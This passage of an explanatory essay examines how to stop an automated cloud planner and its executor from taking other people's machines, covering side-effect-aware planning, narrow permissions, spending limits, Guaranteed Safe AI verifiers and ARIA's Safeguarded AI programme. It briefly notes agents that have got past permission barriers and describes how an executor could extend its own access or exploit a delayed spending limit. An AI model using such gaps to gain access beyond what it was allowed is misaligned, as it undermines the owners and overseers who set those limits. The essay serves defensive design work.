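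Klassen and colleagues describe a planning method from their earlier work that tries to identify which side effects are bad for others. The model has to include the other agents. The planner can minimize one of three quantities: the number of possible goals that its plan makes unreachable for those agents, the number that it makes unreachable for agents who follow particular policies, or the number of state variables that change. They translate each of these into a planning problem with costs, so that existing kinds of planner can solve it.

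The choice of measure matters in the service example. Suppose a customer wants to finish its invoices by morning and always starts the job on its own machine at midnight. If the service occupies that machine, the customer can still reach its goal by renting another one, so the first measure counts no harm. The second measure counts harm because it assumes the customer follows its usual routine, which now fails. Counting changed variables does not distinguish the customer's machine from one in the pool.

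If the machine is idle all night, using it makes none of the customer's work goals unreachable, so a planner that protects only these goals may use it without asking. The modeller could add a customer goal that nobody else runs programs on the machine. This would let the method represent consent, but somebody first has to realize that the customer has such a goal. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible goals by hand, in models they built to include the relevant effects. They suggest learning typical goals and social norms from data, and say the method still needs faster algorithms and a way to account for action costs.

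Asking people is another option. Klassen and colleagues cite a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that asks users which features of the state the agent may safely change, which again works only for features that the model contains. They also discuss a method by Nguyen and colleagues that generates several different plans and lets the user pick one. The user may know about effects that the model can't represent and choose a plan that avoids them. For example, a manager might reject a plan with `add_site` because the only available building belongs to somebody else. But the manager would have no reason to reject ten copies of `add_node` without knowing which machines the executor intends to use, so the plans would have to include them.

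### Limits on the executor

The engineers can leave the planner unchanged and restrict what its executor can do, using the same methods as for any other program with access to valuable systems. One method is a closed list of vetted refinements, which narrow permissions make much harder to bypass. The company gives the executor a login that works only on machines assigned to the service, and keeps the support login in a separate store that releases it only for an open repair request. The twenty customers' machines are then unavailable, whatever the planner's model or objective. If the executor's login also doesn't work on the other team's machines, nine machines remain.

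Withholding a permission is more reliable than writing a rule. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested often broke rules they had read, but an executor without the support login can't use it, even if it ignores the rule. Permissions can still allow more than they appear to. An executor that is allowed to create new logins, or to read a file that contains an old one, can extend its own access.

How well a spending limit works also depends on when charges count against it. Suppose a limit of 250 applies only to charges the cloud provider has reported, which it does once an hour. An executor that starts a machine every eight minutes can rent seven in the first hour, at a cost of 350, before the limit takes effect. If the system instead sets aside 50 from the limit before each rental, and refuses the rental when less than 50 remains, the executor stops at five machines.

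These measures reduce the company's flexibility somewhat. If traffic surges at night, the service can't grow past 45 nodes even when 60 would keep it running, and nobody may be awake to raise the limit. Companies often prepare for this with a powerful emergency login, which an executor might also find. Permissions also do little to limit the use of shared resources that come with a permitted machine. An executor allowed to run 45 nodes can use as much network capacity as those nodes need, unless the company sets a separate traffic quota.

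Software that enforces permissions can also have faults, and agents have got past such barriers before, as in the o1-preview and Hugging Face cases. Narrow permissions therefore protect very well against a script or a planner with a few fixed actions, but less well against an executor that can find and exploit flaws. Klassen and colleagues suggest that programs that monitor whether the goal is still achievable during execution should also track which side effects have occurred or might occur. For example, the company could send the machines' owners a daily list of every machine the service ran on.

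### A separate model for checking plans

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter arrangement with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI's output takes effect only after the verifier approves it.

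The verifier can use a richer world model than the one the planner searches. The service planner could keep its three variables, which make the search fast, while the verifier's model also includes owners. But whether `add_node` is acceptable depends on which machine the executor will use, so the verifier has to check the executor's commands as well as the plan.

A stronger proof can't account for a variable that the planner's model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that automated planners can verify their own output, because they can generate plans that reach the goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. The original service planner could do this correctly for any specification about `nodes`, `throughput` and `uptime`, but its proofs would not show whether a customer loses a machine.

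Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to causal models that experts have fully audited and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs that a person can read and check. Specifications must exclude unbounded measures, such as "as many nodes as possible", because a system should be able to satisfy a specification completely and then have no reason to do more.

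The guarantees account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Shorter plans with frequent checks therefore give much stronger guarantees. The calculation requires knowing ε, which is hard to estimate when the errors come from facts that nobody thought to include in the model.

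One of their examples is similar to the service planner. The system manages a computing centre for many tenants and has to prevent unauthorized programs from using the machines. Its specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing and protection against break-ins. Its world model covers tenant separation, resource allocation and secure hardware. The example is a sketch of a few lines, with no implementation or test.

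### Whether the world model can be good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. But by their definition, it should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. An effect can be relevant through a long chain of causes, so a specification with one variable may need a model with many.

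Andrew Dickson doubts that such models are achievable for the most serious risks. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, quotes several of his objections. He argues that any proof would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Engineers proved that the onboard software for the Perseverance mission to Mars would run correctly, but not that the landing would succeed. A useful model would also need detailed data about initial conditions. And if a machine comes with a proof of safety, its user has no simple way to confirm that the proof describes that machine.

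The reply accepts that proofs concern models, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. A sound overapproximation applies this idea to behaviour by including everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. If every behaviour in the model is safe, so is the real one, even if nobody knows the exact initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all.

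The reply also relies on monitors that compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a backup system when they diverge. Its example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers simulated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although its error had no certified limit. A monitor could detect when a ball doesn't behave as the simulation predicts.

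This kind of monitor would miss most of the problems in the service example. A seizure matches the original model's predictions as well as a rental does. The other team's slow backup wouldn't trigger an alarm either, because the model makes no prediction about it.

Even so, ownership of machines is one of the easier cases for guaranteed safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the approach suits domains with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is less suited to chatbots and problems that depend on individual people's actions. Consent is an individual action, but the verifier only has to look up whether a customer has consented, not predict whether they will. Dickson's objections about initial conditions matter little when the relevant facts are in a register of a few hundred machines.

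His question about matching a proof to a machine is harder to dismiss, because a register can be out of date. The reply proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can identify machine 17, but they can't show that the company sold it last week if nobody updated the register.

### Writing "takes nothing from others" as a specification

The service's specification has to refer to consent rather than ownership. A rule against taking anything the operator doesn't own would, read literally, forbid renting and even sending a request over the internet, since the request passes through other companies' equipment. Consent can be limited to a particular purpose. The customers agreed to let the company log in to their machines, but only for repairs. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably reject anyone without the correct credentials among the easier early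 goals. Such machines wouldn't have protected these customers, because the executor had the correct credentials.

A narrower rule, which is much easier to state, lets the executor start a program on a machine only if it holds an unexpired permit, signed by the machine's owner, that names this use. Software can check this for each command without predicting anything. The rule would prevent the seizures in the running example, as long as the executor can't forge permits or obtain them improperly and the system has a correct record of whose signature is valid for each machine. It wouldn't protect the other team's backup, because the service harms the backup by using a link it has permission to use. A rule about "everything that anyone could lose" would cover the link, but someone would have to list what people can lose, and any list would have gaps.

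The engineers could instead treat everything outside the model as unsafe. If this forbids a plan from changing anything the model leaves out, only the empty plan passes, and perhaps not even that, since computing a plan uses electricity and gives off heat. If it only forbids the executor from sending commands to machines outside the model, it is the closed list again. The planner remains useful under this second rule, because the service still gets nine of its ten nodes.

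The engineers can limit how much of a shared resource the service uses without knowing who else uses it. Suppose they reserve 1.5 gigabits per second of the link for unknown users and assume that every node always uses its maximum of 0.2. The service can then run 42 nodes instead of 45. These use 8.4, which leaves enough for the backup even though the model doesn't include it. If the nodes average only 0.1 during the backup, all 45 would have used just 4.5, and the company gave up three nodes unnecessarily.

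The reply to the critics gives a biological example of the same drawback. It proposes guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check avoids the need to simulate an entire body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies.

The reply suggests also limiting the loss by having the verifier check only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the checks are repeated, each one has to cover only a couple of steps. For the service, the backup controller might stop the newest node and return the machine. That works well for a rental the company can cancel, but it can't restore a customer's work after the executor has wiped their machine. The designers would therefore have to decide in advance which losses count as recoverable, which again requires knowing what other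 people have on their machines.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to develop these methods through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that Dalrymple originally led. The programme's 2024 plan was to demonstrate useful AI systems with mathematical guarantees and to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that checks its output.

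According to ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders later stopped a planned round of machine-learning funding because they expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without it. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann redirects the £18m for that work to tools that let AI agents write and check formal models. Ammann also considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and puts the emphasis on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

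The first applications are in cybersecurity. The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight projects totalling £22m. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems, but the existing projects of that kind will run to completion.

Formal verification has a better record in software security than in modelling the wider world. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and the current programme aims to reduce it with AI. If it succeeds, companies could make the software that restricts an executor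 much harder to break. They would still have to decide which machines the executor may use and keep that list up to date.
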